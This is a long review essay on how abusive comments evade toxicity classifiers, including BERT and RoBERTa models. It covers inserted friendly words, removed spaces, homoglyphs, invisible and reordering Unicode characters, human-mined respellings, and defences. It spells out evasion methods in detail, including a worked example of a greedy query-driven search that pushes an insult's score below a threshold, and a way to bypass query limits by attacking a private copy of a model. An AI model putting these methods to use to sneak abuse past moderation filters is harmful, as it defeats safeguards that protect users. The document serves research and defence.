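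Other additions do make an abusive text harmless. Calabrese and colleagues collected 317 templates from real tweets that quote someone and either disagree with them or simply report what they said. Placing an insult inside one of these templates leaves its wording intact, but the new post condemns or reports the abuse. Adding "not" can have the same effect, as in "you're not an idiot". So can adding "love", since most people would take "love you, idiot" from a friend as affection. The toy model gives that message 0.73, the same score as an insult with a stray "love" at the end. The added word should lower the score only for the affectionate message, but a model that only adds up word weights cannot distinguish the two.

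Gröndahl and colleagues suggest returning to lists of hateful keywords and ignoring all other words. In the toy model, this sets the weight of "love" to zero, so "you idiot love" scores 0.95 again. But "love you, idiot" also scores 0.95, and so does a victim's complaint that quotes the insult. The same team had shown that Perspective gave friendly sentences high scores when they contained a swear word, and a keyword list would make that kind of error more often. Removing spaces also still works against a keyword list, since "youidiot" scores 0.27 unless the program searches for keywords inside longer strings. The team also suggests treating hate speech as an anomaly in ordinary language, but they did not build such a detector.

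Gröndahl and colleagues also claim, too strongly, that enough harmless material can in principle force any text classifier to a chosen answer. If a program scored each sentence separately and acted on the highest score, adding a friendly sentence at the end would make no difference. Kahu and Ahuja describe how Perspective offered scores for individual sentences. Scoring sentences separately would lose the context that shows when an insult is only being reported, and an attacker could still put a friendly word inside the abusive sentence. Still, the example shows that the weakness lies in how a classifier combines evidence, which developers can change.

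### How much "love" added to the combined attack

Gröndahl and colleagues combined the edits because they could not be sure how a given model would treat an unknown token on its own. Adding a friendly word should push the score towards harmless regardless of the token's effect. They chose "love" by intuition and added it once to keep the text readable.

The scores of all five word models fell to between 0.00 and 0.01, as they had when only the spaces were removed. The character-based logistic regression fell to 0.52, compared with 0.54 from removing the spaces alone, and the other character model fell to 0.55, compared with 0.56. Adding "love" therefore had almost no measurable effect on these seven classifiers. It was included in case a model treated unknown tokens as a sign of toxicity.

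On Perspective, four of the nine sentences scored 0.35 after the combined attack, four scored 0.37 and one scored 0.15. That sentences with such different content produced only three different scores suggests that Perspective received little more than an unknown token and "love". Gröndahl and colleagues report no scores for either edit alone, but Kahu and Ahuja's result makes it likely that removing the spaces caused most of the drop in scores here too.

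Khieu's project appears to provide the missing test of "love" alone. Adding the word lowered the LSTM's score from 0.70 to 0.14 and the character-based logistic regression's from 0.76 to 0.55. The second drop is hard to reconcile with the combined attack, where "love" lowered a similar model's score by 0.02. Gröndahl and colleagues had not published their code, so Khieu rebuilt the attacks and chose the settings that came closest to their results. His scores for "love" are close to theirs for 10 to 50 added words, which include 0.15 for the LSTM, so he may have inserted the word many times. His results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of adding a single word.

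Khieu's defence was to find words that break the grammar of a sentence and delete those with a neutral or positive meaning. This restored the LSTM to 0.68. In *No "Love" Lost*, the conference version of the project, Moh, Moh and Khieu (2020) argue that such clean-up makes significant retraining unnecessary. However, an attacker can add "I love this site" after the insult without breaking any grammar rule, so the filter should leave the phrase in place.

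### Later tests on transformers

The 2018 models predate BERT. Transformers like BERT relate every word in a text to every other word, so they can in principle learn that an insult counts no matter how much harmless text surrounds it. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2019) tested this with a mild form of padding, using a program that found stretches of non-toxic words in a comment and repeated them at the end. The table gives BERT's recall.

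| Edit | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.914 | 0.721 |
| Repeated neutral words | 0.882 | 0.650 |
| Altered letters in toxic words | 0.608 | 0.313 |

Padding made BERT miss about three more toxic comments in every 100 on Wikipedia and seven more on Twitter. Altering letters caused ten times as many additional misses on Wikipedia and nearly six times as many on Twitter. Kurita and colleagues attribute the difference to altered letters removing the evidence of toxicity, while extra words only dilute it. But their padding consisted of neutral words from the comment itself, so it tested dilution without the counter-evidence that a word like "love" provides. BERT's small losses therefore do not show that it would still detect a toxic comment after someone added a well-chosen friendly word.

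Subword tokenizers should also weaken the other attack, because they cut "youareanidiot" into several known pieces instead of one unknown token. A 2022 test suggests that this is not enough. Wunderlin obtained the original attack code, replaced "love" with the German "Liebe", and applied the attack to 2,550 German social media posts and newspaper comments, 213 of them hate speech. She tested Perspective's score for attacks on someone's identity, with a threshold of 0.65, and HateMonitors, a classifier that passes vectors from BERT and a second language model to a set of decision trees.

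| Edit | Perspective | HateMonitors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.249 |
| Spaces added at random | 0.214 | 0.093 |
| Spaces removed | 0.165 | 0.017 |
| Spaces removed, "Liebe" added | 0.128 | 0.000 |

These are again F1 scores on the hateful class. The attacks rank in the same order as in 2018, and removing spaces does more harm than adding them. The model behind HateMonitors had presumably learned little from text without spaces, so it received known pieces in unfamiliar sequences. However, both classifiers performed poorly even before the attacks. HateMonitors recognised only one of the 213 posts as hate speech, and Wunderlin had to count its "offensive" label as a hit too to get a usable baseline. The effect of "Liebe" was also uneven. Adding it to the newspaper comments raised Perspective's F1 from 0.109 to 0.164. That set had only 39 hateful comments, and Wunderlin also altered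 the harmless ones, so the word may simply have reduced the number of false alarms.

Two transformers with the same score on an ordinary test can differ under attack. *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling* (2022) describes five copies of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. All reached an F1 of about 80%, but two with identical F1 scores were 12 points apart on the AAA tests. Those tests combine hashtags with quoted and prepended abuse, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the friendly hashtags.

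More recently, *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) found that a model's internal representations of toxic texts moved closer to those of harmless texts as the share of surrounding harmless words increased.

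## Lookalike and invisible characters, and automated search for the damaging edit

In July 2000, scammers collected PayPal passwords through a site at paypaI.com, spelled with a capital I in place of the final small l. Many fonts draw the two letters identically, but computers store them as different numbers. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) describe the PayPal scam as the earliest case they found of scammers using lookalike characters in a web address. Replacing letters with lookalikes also works against toxicity classifiers.

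### How two strings look the same and differ in code

Unicode, the standard that most software uses for text, gives every character a number called a code point. Fonts supply the shapes, and most draw Latin e (code point 101) and Cyrillic е (1077) alike. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) shows three more characters that resemble e, including ℮, the "estimated" sign found on food packaging. Unicode had 143,859 characters in 2021, so an attacker has many lookalikes to choose from.

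Invisible characters control where a line can break, whether neighbouring letters join, and whether text runs left to right or right to left. Persian spelling and many emoji depend on them, so a site can't treat every invisible character as an attack.

Papers often group several different edits together as "visual" attacks.

| Edit | Example | What a reader sees | What the tokenizer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
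| Leetspeak | id10t | Digits in the word | Digits between Latin letters |
| Accented letters | ídíót | Marks on the letters | Different letters, unless it strips accents |
| Homoglyphs | idiоt, with a Cyrillic о | Usually nothing unusual | A foreign letter in a Latin word |
| Invisible characters | "idiot" with a zero-width space inside | Nothing unusual | An extra character, which may split the word |
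| Reordering characters | "toidi" stored, "idiot" displayed | Nothing unusual | The letters in their stored order |
| Deletion characters | "idqiot" with a backspace after the q | "idiot" or "idqiot", depending on the program | All the letters, including the q |

Accents are the easiest of these changes to undo. Unicode defines é as equivalent to e plus an accent mark, so a program can separate the two and drop the mark. The lower-case version of BERT's tokenizer does this to every text, so most accents don't affect it. Unicode does not define Cyrillic о and Latin o as equivalent, so undoing a homoglyph requires a separate table of lookalikes.

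A single homoglyph can also hide a whole word. If WordPiece has no piece for the foreign letter, it replaces the entire word with the unknown token. Otherwise, it splits the word into unfamiliar pieces, as it does with "id.iot".

### VIPER: random visual substitution

Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, tested visual substitution with VIPER, a program that replaces each character with probability *p*, picking the replacement from a set of similar characters. In the easy version, each letter has one fixed accented form. In the harder version, the set contains characters whose Unicode descriptions include the same letter in the same case. Some of these are homoglyphs, while others look quite different, such as Cyrillic и for i.

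Six university employees and students tried to type out the original sentences. Even when VIPER altered 80% of the characters, they recovered at least 93% of them on average, and the easy accents hardly affected the participants. The sentences were not toxic comments, so the test measured legibility but not whether readers still find an altered insult toxic.

Eger and colleagues then ran VIPER on four language tasks. Toxic-comment classification was the least affected, with AUC falling by 30% only when *p* reached 0.9. Guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5, so a classifier that started at 0.96 would drop to 0.67 and lose nearly two thirds of its advantage over guessing.

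The classifier built its word vectors from characters, so it had no unknown words. But its character vectors captured almost nothing about what characters look like. For example, the vectors closest to the one for "e" included those of Chinese characters. Accents did about as much damage as substitutes that people found much harder to read, so an attacker had no reason to choose the less readable edit.

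At *p* = 0.1, 24.1% of toxic comments received a lower total score across six toxicity categories. Eger and colleagues call this the success rate, although it includes any drop in the total, even one too small to flip a label.

Random edits are also wasteful. At *p* = 0.1, the chance that VIPER changes at least one letter of "idiot" is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and at *p* = 0.4 it is 92%. *On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (2022) used the lower setting for readability and the higher one for a better chance of success. The effect also depends heavily on which word VIPER alters. In one of Eger and colleagues' examples, altering an insult lowered the total from 3.29 to 0.11, while altering "he" in another comment raised it from 3.26 to 3.39.

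### Homoglyphs on their own

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Cooper, Surdeanu and Blanco, 2023) studies tweets in which homoglyphs masked hate speech, so this disguise also occurs outside the laboratory. *Data interference* (2025), an article about emojis and homoglyphs in language research, cites it as evidence that homoglyphs can disrupt hate-speech detection.

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested homoglyphs against a RoBERTa model that detects machine-written text rather than toxicity. Replacing 5% of the characters, about 15 per text, let 13% of the texts evade detection. Replacing either 20% or 30% let 41% evade it. The paper suggests that homoglyphs turn common tokens into rare or unknown ones. Rare tokens are the likelier cause, because RoBERTa's tokenizer can encode any character as bytes. Hiding a short insult may take far fewer homoglyphs, because the insult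 often depends on one or two words, while evidence of machine writing is probably spread over the whole text.

### *Bad Characters*: edits that nobody can see

Spammers and phishers used invisible characters before researchers tried them on language models. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a phishing method from 2018 that got malicious links past Microsoft's filters by putting zero-width characters inside the links. It identifies 24 characters that an attacker could use this way.

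Boucher and colleagues compared invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions, with at most five edits per sentence. A reordering stores letters out of order and adds control characters that make them display in the right order. Their method gives 2^(*n*−1) ways to store a string of *n* characters, so "stupid" has 32 stored versions that all look normal on screen.

Boucher and colleagues' main toxicity test used an open-source classifier from IBM and 250 toxic sentences from Wikipedia discussions. Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions reduced the classifier's performance by up to 75%, but invisible characters had no effect, which the researchers thought was probably because the tokenizer ignored them. Invisible characters also failed against two other models in the study, one built on BERT and the other on a smaller version of it. BERT's standard tokenizer discards control and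 formatting characters. This removes a zero-width space completely, but it doesn't put reordered letters back in place, and discarding a backspace leaves behind the extra letter inserted before it.

In one deletion attack, a program inserted five extra letters, each followed by a backspace, into "You are a coward and a fool", and the sentence's toxicity score fell from 96.8% to 8.2%. Without the backspaces, the stored text is "You akre aq Acoward and a fovJol". Software that carries out the backspaces displays the original sentence, but web browsers generally don't carry them out, so people reading a comment page would probably see the garbled version. Boucher and colleagues say that deletions are harder to use in practice because most systems don't copy deleted text to the clipboard.

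Invisible characters and homoglyphs are more practical. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) sent both in phone messages, and they arrived intact and looked the same on Android and iOS. The paper then limited its invisible attacks to these two types of character. A discussion site may still strip such characters when someone posts.

Boucher and colleagues repeated the toxicity test on Perspective with 50 sentences. They report that every system in the study, including commercial translation services, was vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of edit. These results date from 2021, before Jigsaw introduced its byte-reading model.

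### Searching for the most damaging edit

VIPER makes its changes without consulting the classifier, whereas DeepWordBug and TextBugger query it. The full search is a greedy loop, meaning that it takes the best option at each step and never goes back:

1. Remove each word in turn and see how far the score falls. The influence of a word *w* is *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *w*).
2. Try several edits on the most influential word.
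3. Keep the edit that gives the lowest score.
4. Stop if the label has flipped. Otherwise, move to the next word.

The program in *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) follows all four steps. It first scores whole sentences and skips those the classifier rates as harmless on their own. For each chosen word, it can insert a space, delete a letter, swap two letters, replace a letter with a similar-looking character or one from a neighbouring key, or substitute a word with a similar meaning. It abandons the attack if the new text's similarity to the original, as measured by a separate language model, falls below 0.8.

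DeepWordBug ranks words either by replacing each one with an unknown token or by comparing the scores of partial sentences. It then misspells the highest-ranked words until it reaches a limit on changed characters, without comparing edits or checking whether the label has already flipped.

An attack on a word model loses little by not comparing different misspellings of a word, because the model turns nearly all of them into the same unknown token. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* found that the type of misspelling made little difference, but the choice of words made a large one. Across eight datasets of news topics, reviews, spam and similar texts, misspelling random words cut an LSTM's accuracy by 7% on average, while misspelling the words that DeepWordBug ranked highest cut it by up to 68%.

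### A worked example

In an invented example, a classifier gives the sentence "Frankly you are a stupid idiot" a toxicity score of 0.94, above the threshold of 0.8. The program first scores the sentence several times, leaving out a different word each time.

| Word removed | Score | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Frankly | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| you | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| are | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| a | 0.94 | 0.00 |
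| stupid | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| idiot | 0.81 | 0.13 |

"Idiot" has the most influence on the score, so the program tries five edits on it. "Fool" gives a score of 0.90, "idot" 0.87, "idoit" 0.86, "id iot" 0.84 and "id1ot" 0.82. The program keeps "id1ot" because it lowers the score the most, but the score is still above the threshold.

The program keeps "id1ot" and moves to "stupid". TextBugger only inserts spaces into words of fewer than six letters, so four edits remain. The sentence scores 0.83 with "foolish", 0.52 with "stpid", 0.49 with "stuipd" and 0.41 with "stup1d". The program keeps "stup1d" and stops, because 0.41 is below 0.8. It has used 16 queries: one for the original sentence, six for the ranking and nine for the edits.

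Removing "stupid" from the original lowered the score by only 0.08, but disguising it when "idiot" was already disguised lowered the score by 0.41. This is because either insult alone was enough to keep the score high. In a comment with ten insults, removing any one of them would barely change the score, so the ranking would be of little use to the program. This may be another reason why Brown and colleagues' attack failed on longer comments with many toxic words.

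### Results on toxic comments

Li and colleagues tested both programs on Wikipedia comments of up to 200 words, using five services and models available in 2018. The table gives attack success rates.

| Target | DeepWordBug | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 33.5% | 60.1% |
| IBM Natural Language Classifier | 9.1% | 61.8% |
| Facebook fastText | 31.8% | 58.2% |
| ParallelDots | 79.3% | 82.1% |
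| Aylien | 53.1% | 68.4% |

On Perspective, TextBugger changed 5.6% of the words, or about three in a comment of average length, while DeepWordBug changed 10%. On all five targets, TextBugger most often replaced a letter with a similar-looking character or one from a neighbouring key. Li and colleagues treated a Perspective score below 0.5 as non-toxic. A smaller drop in score would have been enough against a site with a threshold of 0.8.

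*ReinforceBug* (2021), which presents a competing attack, disputes that TextBugger makes only small changes. In its tests, TextBugger altered more than 59% of the words on average, and in a set of tweets it changed nearly 98% of the web addresses, which would break the links. Li and colleagues' own figures for toxic comments range from 4% of words changed on ParallelDots to 32% on Aylien. The amount of editing evidently depends heavily on the target and the texts, so the figure of three words per comment on Perspective is not typical of all classifiers.

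Invisible edits can succeed about as often as TextBugger and DeepWordBug without leaving visible mistakes. Boucher and colleagues found this against a RoBERTa model when they allowed ten edits per text. The model judged whether one sentence follows from another, so the result is only weak evidence of how such a model would handle toxicity.

### What the search needs from the classifier

The loop requires a numerical score after each query and enough queries to finish. Editing *k* words in a text of *n* words, with five edits tried on each, takes about 1 + *n* + 5*k* queries. Editing three words in a 55-word comment takes 71, or fewer if the program can skip harmless sentences. Boucher and colleagues used an evolutionary search, which starts with 32 random sets of edits and recombines them for up to ten rounds. It can find combinations that a greedy loop misses but takes about 350 queries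 per sentence.

Someone posting a comment usually can't see the classifier's score or make enough attempts to run this search. In the worked example, a commenter under Coral's procedure would get the same warning for the original sentence, all six shortened versions and all five edits of "idiot", so the 12 warnings wouldn't show which word matters. The procedure also allows only one rewording, so the commenter couldn't try all of these versions.

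Boucher and colleagues found a search that worked almost as well without the model's scores. On the sentence-pair task, it succeeded in up to 80.0% of cases with scores and 79.6% with only the final label. But they tried to force each of the three possible labels in turn, including the correct one, so about a third of the attempts succeeded with no edit. The search also had unlimited queries. These results show that hiding the scores is a weak defence by itself, and that limiting queries probably matters more.

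An attacker can get around both limits by running the search on a different model or on a private copy of the target. Perspective returned scores to anyone with API access but restricted the number of calls. Li and colleagues also attacked three models they had trained themselves and sent the resulting texts to Perspective. Between 23% and 38% fooled it, compared with 60% when TextBugger could query Perspective directly. This approach needs no trial queries to the target, but the attacker can't know in advance which texts will work. If a site uses a downloadable open-source classifier, the attacker can run the whole search on a private copy and post only the finished text. The site could still catch that text by cleaning up the characters before scoring or by changing the model before the text is posted.

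## How real users disguise abuse, compared with laboratory edits

People who disguise the insults they post usually do it by hand, without a search program. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) used a method called ANTHRO to collect more than 600,000 altered words from 18 million real texts. They used these words, which include kinds of alteration that TextBugger and VIPER don't produce, to attack toxicity classifiers.

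### What people write

Real users and attack programs make some of the same edits, such as replacing letters with digits. Other edits depend on how a word sounds or what its parts mean.

| Edit | Example | Nearest laboratory edit |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | dirrrty | Doubling one letter |
| Masked letters | st*pid | Leetspeak, which uses a lookalike instead of a blank |
| Hyphens | vac-cine | A dot or space inside the word |
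| Phonetic respelling | republikan | None in TextBugger, VIPER or DeepWordBug |
| Capitals that add a meaning | repubLIEcans | None in TextBugger, VIPER or DeepWordBug |

Some users turn a party's name into an insult by adding a letter and capitals, as in "repubLIEcans", or capitals alone, as in "DemocRATs". These edits add an insult to a harmless word, so they don't fit the definition of an adversarial example, in which the edit hides toxicity already in the original text. The common lower-case version of BERT converts "DemocRATs" to "democrats", so the capitals have no effect on the model and it can't detect the insult. A case-sensitive model such as RoBERTa receives unfamiliar tokens, which may lower its accuracy but preserve the capitals that convey the insult.

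Users also disguise spelling in posts that aren't abusive. In *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues studied Facebook posts that beg for likes and shares, which Facebook tries to detect and demote. They listed ten kinds of edit found in earlier research and in disguised public posts. Examples include "P.l.e.a.s.e", with dots between the letters, and "SH/\RE", with a slash and a backslash forming the A.

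### Why people do it

The same spelling can have several causes. "Stuupid" may be a typo, a drawn-out word for emphasis or an attempt to get past a filter. *CRYPTEXT* (Le, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes two deliberate motives: emphasis, as in "democRATs", and avoiding a platform's censorship, as in "suic1de". Wordplay often accompanies emphasis. Politeness is another motive, especially for masking letters. The ANTHRO paper, for example, prints five swear words with asterisks, presumably to spare its readers.

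Even when the intended word is obvious, it can be unclear whether the writer disguised it on purpose. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, 2025) gives "ducking" as a substitute that people use for a swear word to avoid censorship. Phone keyboards make the same substitution automatically, so the writer may simply not have checked the message.

A site's record of rejected drafts would be the best evidence of motive. If a commenter writes "idiot", gets a warning and submits "id.iot" a minute later, evasion is the only plausible explanation. Without such a record, researchers can look at the rest of the comment. A writer who hits neighbouring keys throughout is probably typing badly, while one who misspells only the insult probably did it on purpose. But a deliberate misspelling may be meant for emphasis or politeness rather than evasion. To find out which, researchers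 could ask the writers, or compare how the same people spell on sites with and without a filter.

The tone of a post is weaker evidence. Le and colleagues built CrypText, a searchable database of altered spellings that can find posts an ordinary keyword search misses. In November 2021 they searched Twitter for three words, first in the normal spelling and then with altered spellings included.

| Word | Negative tweets, normal spelling | Negative tweets, altered spellings included |
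|---|---|---|
| democrats | 67% | 87% |
| republicans | 66% | 84% |
| vaccine | 46% | 61% |

This is consistent with people altering spellings for emphasis as well as to evade filters, since someone who writes "democRATs" is hostile whether or not a filter exists. The 87% figure probably describes only the tweets with altered spellings, or the search returned a similar number of tweets for each spelling. Even if every tweet with an altered "democrats" were negative, such tweets would have to make up about 60% of the results to raise the negative share from 67% to 87%, which can't be true of an ordinary mix of tweets.

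People also disguise words for reasons other than abuse, which matters if a site treats altered spelling as a warning sign in itself, as the CrypText paper suggests. Bhalerao and colleagues point out that some people do it to protect themselves from surveillance or repressive governments. Someone who writes "suic1de" may be looking for help. Penalising all altered spelling would hurt these users along with the abusive ones.

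### How ANTHRO finds altered words

ANTHRO relies on the observation that an altered word usually sounds like the original. A program can compare sounds, but it can't easily check whether two words mean the same thing, so Le and colleagues use a small edit distance as a stand-in for shared meaning. The method has four steps:

1. Collect texts that are likely to contain abuse. The 18 million came from nine sources, including Wikipedia, Twitter, Reddit and search queries, but 12.7 million of them were hateful comments on online news.
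2. Give every distinct word a sound code.
3. Store all words with the same code together.
4. To find variants of a word, look up its code and keep the stored words within a chosen edit distance.

The sound code, SOUNDEX++, extends Soundex, a method designed mainly for matching surnames. Soundex keeps a word's first letter, drops any later vowels and replaces the remaining consonants with digits, using the same digit for similar sounds. "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. SOUNDEX++ also treats lookalikes such as "0" and "o" as the same letter, and it can keep the first two or three letters instead of one. Keeping two letters stops ANTHRO from confusing "moron" with "marine", because their codes become MO650 and MA650 instead of both being M650.

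When ANTHRO is set to keep the first two letters of a word, it encodes "democrats" as DE5263. It keeps "de", drops the later vowels and the final s, and replaces m, c, r and t with 5, 2, 6 and 3. "demokRATs" gets the same code because k has the same digit as c and the code ignores capitals. The two spellings differ by one letter, ignoring capitals, so ANTHRO returns "demokRATs" as a variant of "democrats" if the limit is one edit.

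Le and colleagues limited their attacks to one edit because a higher limit lets in more words with other meanings. Some still get in, such as the surname "Moran", which has the same code as "moron" and differs by one letter. The limit excludes "dirrrty", which has the same code as "dirty" but two extra letters. ANTHRO also misses disguises that change the beginning of a word, such as "ducking", because the code changes too.

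ANTHRO's total of 600,000 includes spellings that no reader would call a disguise, because it counts different capitalisations separately. CrypText holds more than 2 million words under 400,000 sound codes, but those words include correctly spelled ones.

### How many laboratory spellings occur in real comments

Le and colleagues also took a set of offensive words, generated every variant that each attack program could produce, and checked how many of those variants real people had used.

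| Program | Reddit | News comments |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% (11,000 of 152,000) |
| VIPER | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% (25 of 19,000) |
| DeepWordBug | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% (51 of 19,000) |
| ANTHRO | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% (16,000 of 29,000) |

The Reddit and news comment columns can't be compared. For Reddit, the team used five very common swear words and counted a variant only if at least 50 different people had written it. For news comments, they used more than 3,000 offensive words and counted any variant that appeared in the 34 million comments. The 50-person requirement lowered the Reddit percentages, but two other differences probably raised them. Reddit's collection is far larger, at over 5 billion comments, and people have had more occasion to vary a common swear word than a rare one.

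ANTHRO also has a built-in advantage, because people had already written every spelling it returns. Its result measures how often spellings from one collection turn up in another. The 34 million news comments were apparently separate from the texts ANTHRO had mined, but most of those texts were also news comments. Even though the sources were so similar, 44% of ANTHRO's variants did not reappear. Many disguises are evidently rare or invented on the spot, so a list of known spellings will always be incomplete.

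TextBugger looks worse by percentage than by count. It produced 11,000 spellings that occur in real news comments, about two thirds as many as ANTHRO, but it also produced 141,000 that do not. A developer who wants to cover many real disguises could still use TextBugger's output, but ANTHRO's is better for a realistic test. VIPER and DeepWordBug are poor choices for either purpose, because the accents and lookalike letters they use in this comparison hardly ever appear in the comments.

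### Attacks with borrowed spellings

ANTHRO attacks with the same greedy search as TextBugger but takes its replacements from the mined spellings. Le and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying, then tested the attack on the resulting classifiers. The table averages the attack success rates over the three datasets.

| Attack | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
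| ANTHRO | 75% | 85% |
| TextBugger | 83% | 79% |
| DeepWordBug | 58% | 44% |
| VIPER | 7% | nearly 100% |
| ANTHRO and TextBugger combined | 89% | 92% |

ANTHRO does better on RoBERTa partly because RoBERTa is case-sensitive, and spellings like "democRATs" affect only case-sensitive models. An attack's success rate is a poor measure of everyday risk. VIPER, for example, defeated RoBERTa almost every time, but Reddit users regularly used only one of its 31 variants.

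The paper's summary reports success rates for ANTHRO of about 83% on BERT and 91% on RoBERTa, but these figures are for the combined attack, measured after programs had tried to clean up the altered text. For each word, the combined attack can use either a mined spelling or one of TextBugger's edits, so it no longer uses only spellings that people have written. Human raters still judged its output closer to the original meaning, and more like human writing, than TextBugger's.

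Perspective was much less vulnerable to mined spellings when no program searched for the most damaging ones. On 200 toxic comments, its precision fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when Le and colleagues replaced a random quarter of the words, and to 0.82 when they replaced half. Under the combined attack, it fell to 0.12. Precision in the usual sense would be 1 on a set with no harmless comments, so these numbers are probably the share of toxic comments that Perspective caught. The CrypText paper reports a drop of nearly 10% in Perspective's accuracy at a setting of 25%, which is larger than in the earlier test but still modest. Both results predate 2024, and Jigsaw may have retrained Perspective since.

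Random replacement probably understates what people can do, because it alters "the" as readily as "idiot". Aggarwal and Zesch (2022), in *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, asked people to select the words they would disguise in a post, then tested the effect with 12 kinds of disguise on four datasets. Detectors were almost as vulnerable to these choices as to an attack that uses the model's parameters, and much more vulnerable to them than to dictionary-based disguises that did not target particular words. People can evidently tell which words matter without seeing the detector's score. But the study does not show how often people disguise words this way unprompted.

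### Training on the mined spellings

Le and colleagues also used ANTHRO as a defence. They mined a second set of spellings from 34 million news comments that the attack had not used, and retrained BERT on equal numbers of original and altered examples. ANTHRO's average success rate fell from 75% to 35%. The combined attack's success rate fell less, from 82% to 72% on toxic comments and from 88% to 67% on cyberbullying. On comments with randomly chosen mined spellings, the retrained model's precision was 3% to 14% higher than Perspective's.

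These gains show that the spellings in one collection help with those in another, which is encouraging because many variants are rare. However, the same mining rules produced both sets, so disguises that the rules miss, such as a changed first letter, were absent from both the training and test data.

The team's other defence was a classifier that receives only sound codes. ANTHRO succeeded against it in 2% to 15% of cases. This low rate was almost guaranteed, because every ANTHRO variant has the same sound code as the original word. TextBugger often changes the sound by moving or deleting letters, and the combined attack succeeded 86% of the time on toxic comments and 92% on cyberbullying.

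### NoisyHate: a test set of human spellings

Le and colleagues did not publish ANTHRO's full list of spellings because attackers could use it. Two members of the team later worked with Ye on NoisyHate, a public dataset for testing detectors. Its altered words come from real posts, and human annotators verified them. In the final version, published in June 2025, Ye and colleagues report that these words differ in their characteristics from the algorithm-generated ones in earlier datasets.

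The dataset is a better guide to the damage from real spellings than an attack that searches for the most harmful variant. In the ANTHRO tests, the combined attack reduced Perspective's performance far more than replacing half the words at random did, so much of the damage came from selecting the most harmful words and spellings.

### How common disguised abuse is

None of these figures measures the share of abusive posts that contain a disguise. ANTHRO and CrypText count distinct spellings, so a spelling one person used once counts as much as one thousands use every day. Their sources also can't be used to estimate a rate, because the researchers chose texts likely to contain abuse and altered words.

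Ali and colleagues collected a better kind of sample, 76,378 random tweets from 100 dates in 2021 and 2022, but they used it to find new toxic terms. They looked for words that appear in similar contexts to known toxic words, and human reviewers rejected 36% of the candidates as harmless or irrelevant. This method finds words that ANTHRO would miss, but the number of new words doesn't measure how many posts are disguised. Ali and colleagues also report that an older hate-speech model was 90% accurate on its original data and 76% accurate on newer posts. New topics and new slurs could explain that drop just as well as disguised spelling.

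Measuring directly how often users disguise abuse would take a lot of reading. Suppose one post in 100 is abusive and one abusive post in ten is disguised. A sample of 76,378 posts would then contain about 76 disguised ones, and people would have to read the whole sample to find them, because a classifier might miss them. On a moderated site, a sample of public posts would also overstate the share of abuse that is disguised, because the filter removes more of the plain insults. Only the platform has the deleted posts and rejected drafts needed to correct for this.

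The share of comments that are disguised, which is the missing figure, largely determines how much disguised spelling matters to a site. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 80% of comments in normal spelling and 65% of disguised ones. Its overall accuracy would be 78.5% if a tenth of comments were disguised and 72.5% if half were. The share may also rise after a site installs a filter, because some commenters start disguising their words only after the filter has stopped them.

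## Whether altered text stays toxic to human readers

A classifier that gives a disguised comment a low score has made a mistake only if people still find the comment toxic. Papers on evasion therefore depend on a short argument:

1. The edit lowered the text's score below the threshold.
2. Readers still see the same abuse in it.
3. So the classifier got the text wrong.

A program can check whether thousands of altered texts fool a classifier, but checking whether they stay toxic to human readers requires people. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) lists 15 papers that introduced attacks on text classifiers. Three of them, including the DeepWordBug paper, tested no readers. Ten give the number of participants, and eight of those used six people or fewer. One of the other two, the TextBugger paper, used 297.

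Many tests on toxicity classifiers assumed that altered text keeps its meaning for human readers. Neither Hosseini and colleagues in 2017 nor Gröndahl and colleagues in 2018 asked readers about their altered sentences, and Lees and colleagues chose substitute characters that "may still be readable". Le and colleagues, who developed ANTHRO, criticize earlier character-based attacks for generally making the same assumption. The criticism is fair to DeepWordBug but not to TextBugger or VIPER, and in VIPER's case six people tried to read the altered text.

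### Recovering the word, taking offence and judging who wrote it

Studies with human readers often combine three questions whose answers can differ for the same text: whether a reader can recover the original word, whether the text is still offensive, and whether it looks like a person wrote it.

Le and colleagues give "gabrage" for "garbage" as an edit that may distort the meaning. Citing a 1987 study by Van Orden, they expect readers to recognise an altered word mainly by its sound, and "gabrage" sounds different from "garbage". But Kurita and colleagues cite 2006 work by Rayner, White and Liversedge, which found that people can read scrambled words with some effort if the words are long enough, especially if the first and last letters stay in place. "Gabrage" has seven letters, keeps the first and last in place, and swaps only one pair. It also isn't another English word that readers could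 mistake for the intended one. Most people would probably understand "this article is gabrage" and find it as contemptuous as the original.

Changing "dumb" to "dub" is a worse edit, although it removes only one letter. "Dub" is itself a word, and "dumb" is so short that few letters remain to suggest it. Someone who reads "what a dub idea" may guess the intended word from context, or may be puzzled and miss the insult, even though the text looks like an ordinary typo.

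Kurita and colleagues point out that "duck" is both a standard word and a disguise for a swear word. Readers can tell which is meant only from the context. Even a reader who recognizes the swear word may find the comment milder than the original, because people also use "duck" to soften their language.

A comment without spaces gets harder to read as it gets longer. "Youareanidiot" takes only a moment, but a 200-word comment becomes an unbroken string of about a thousand letters. A paid participant told to decipher it will probably succeed, apart from occasional ambiguities such as "youarenowhere". Someone scrolling through a forum may give up after the first line and never reach an insult at the end.

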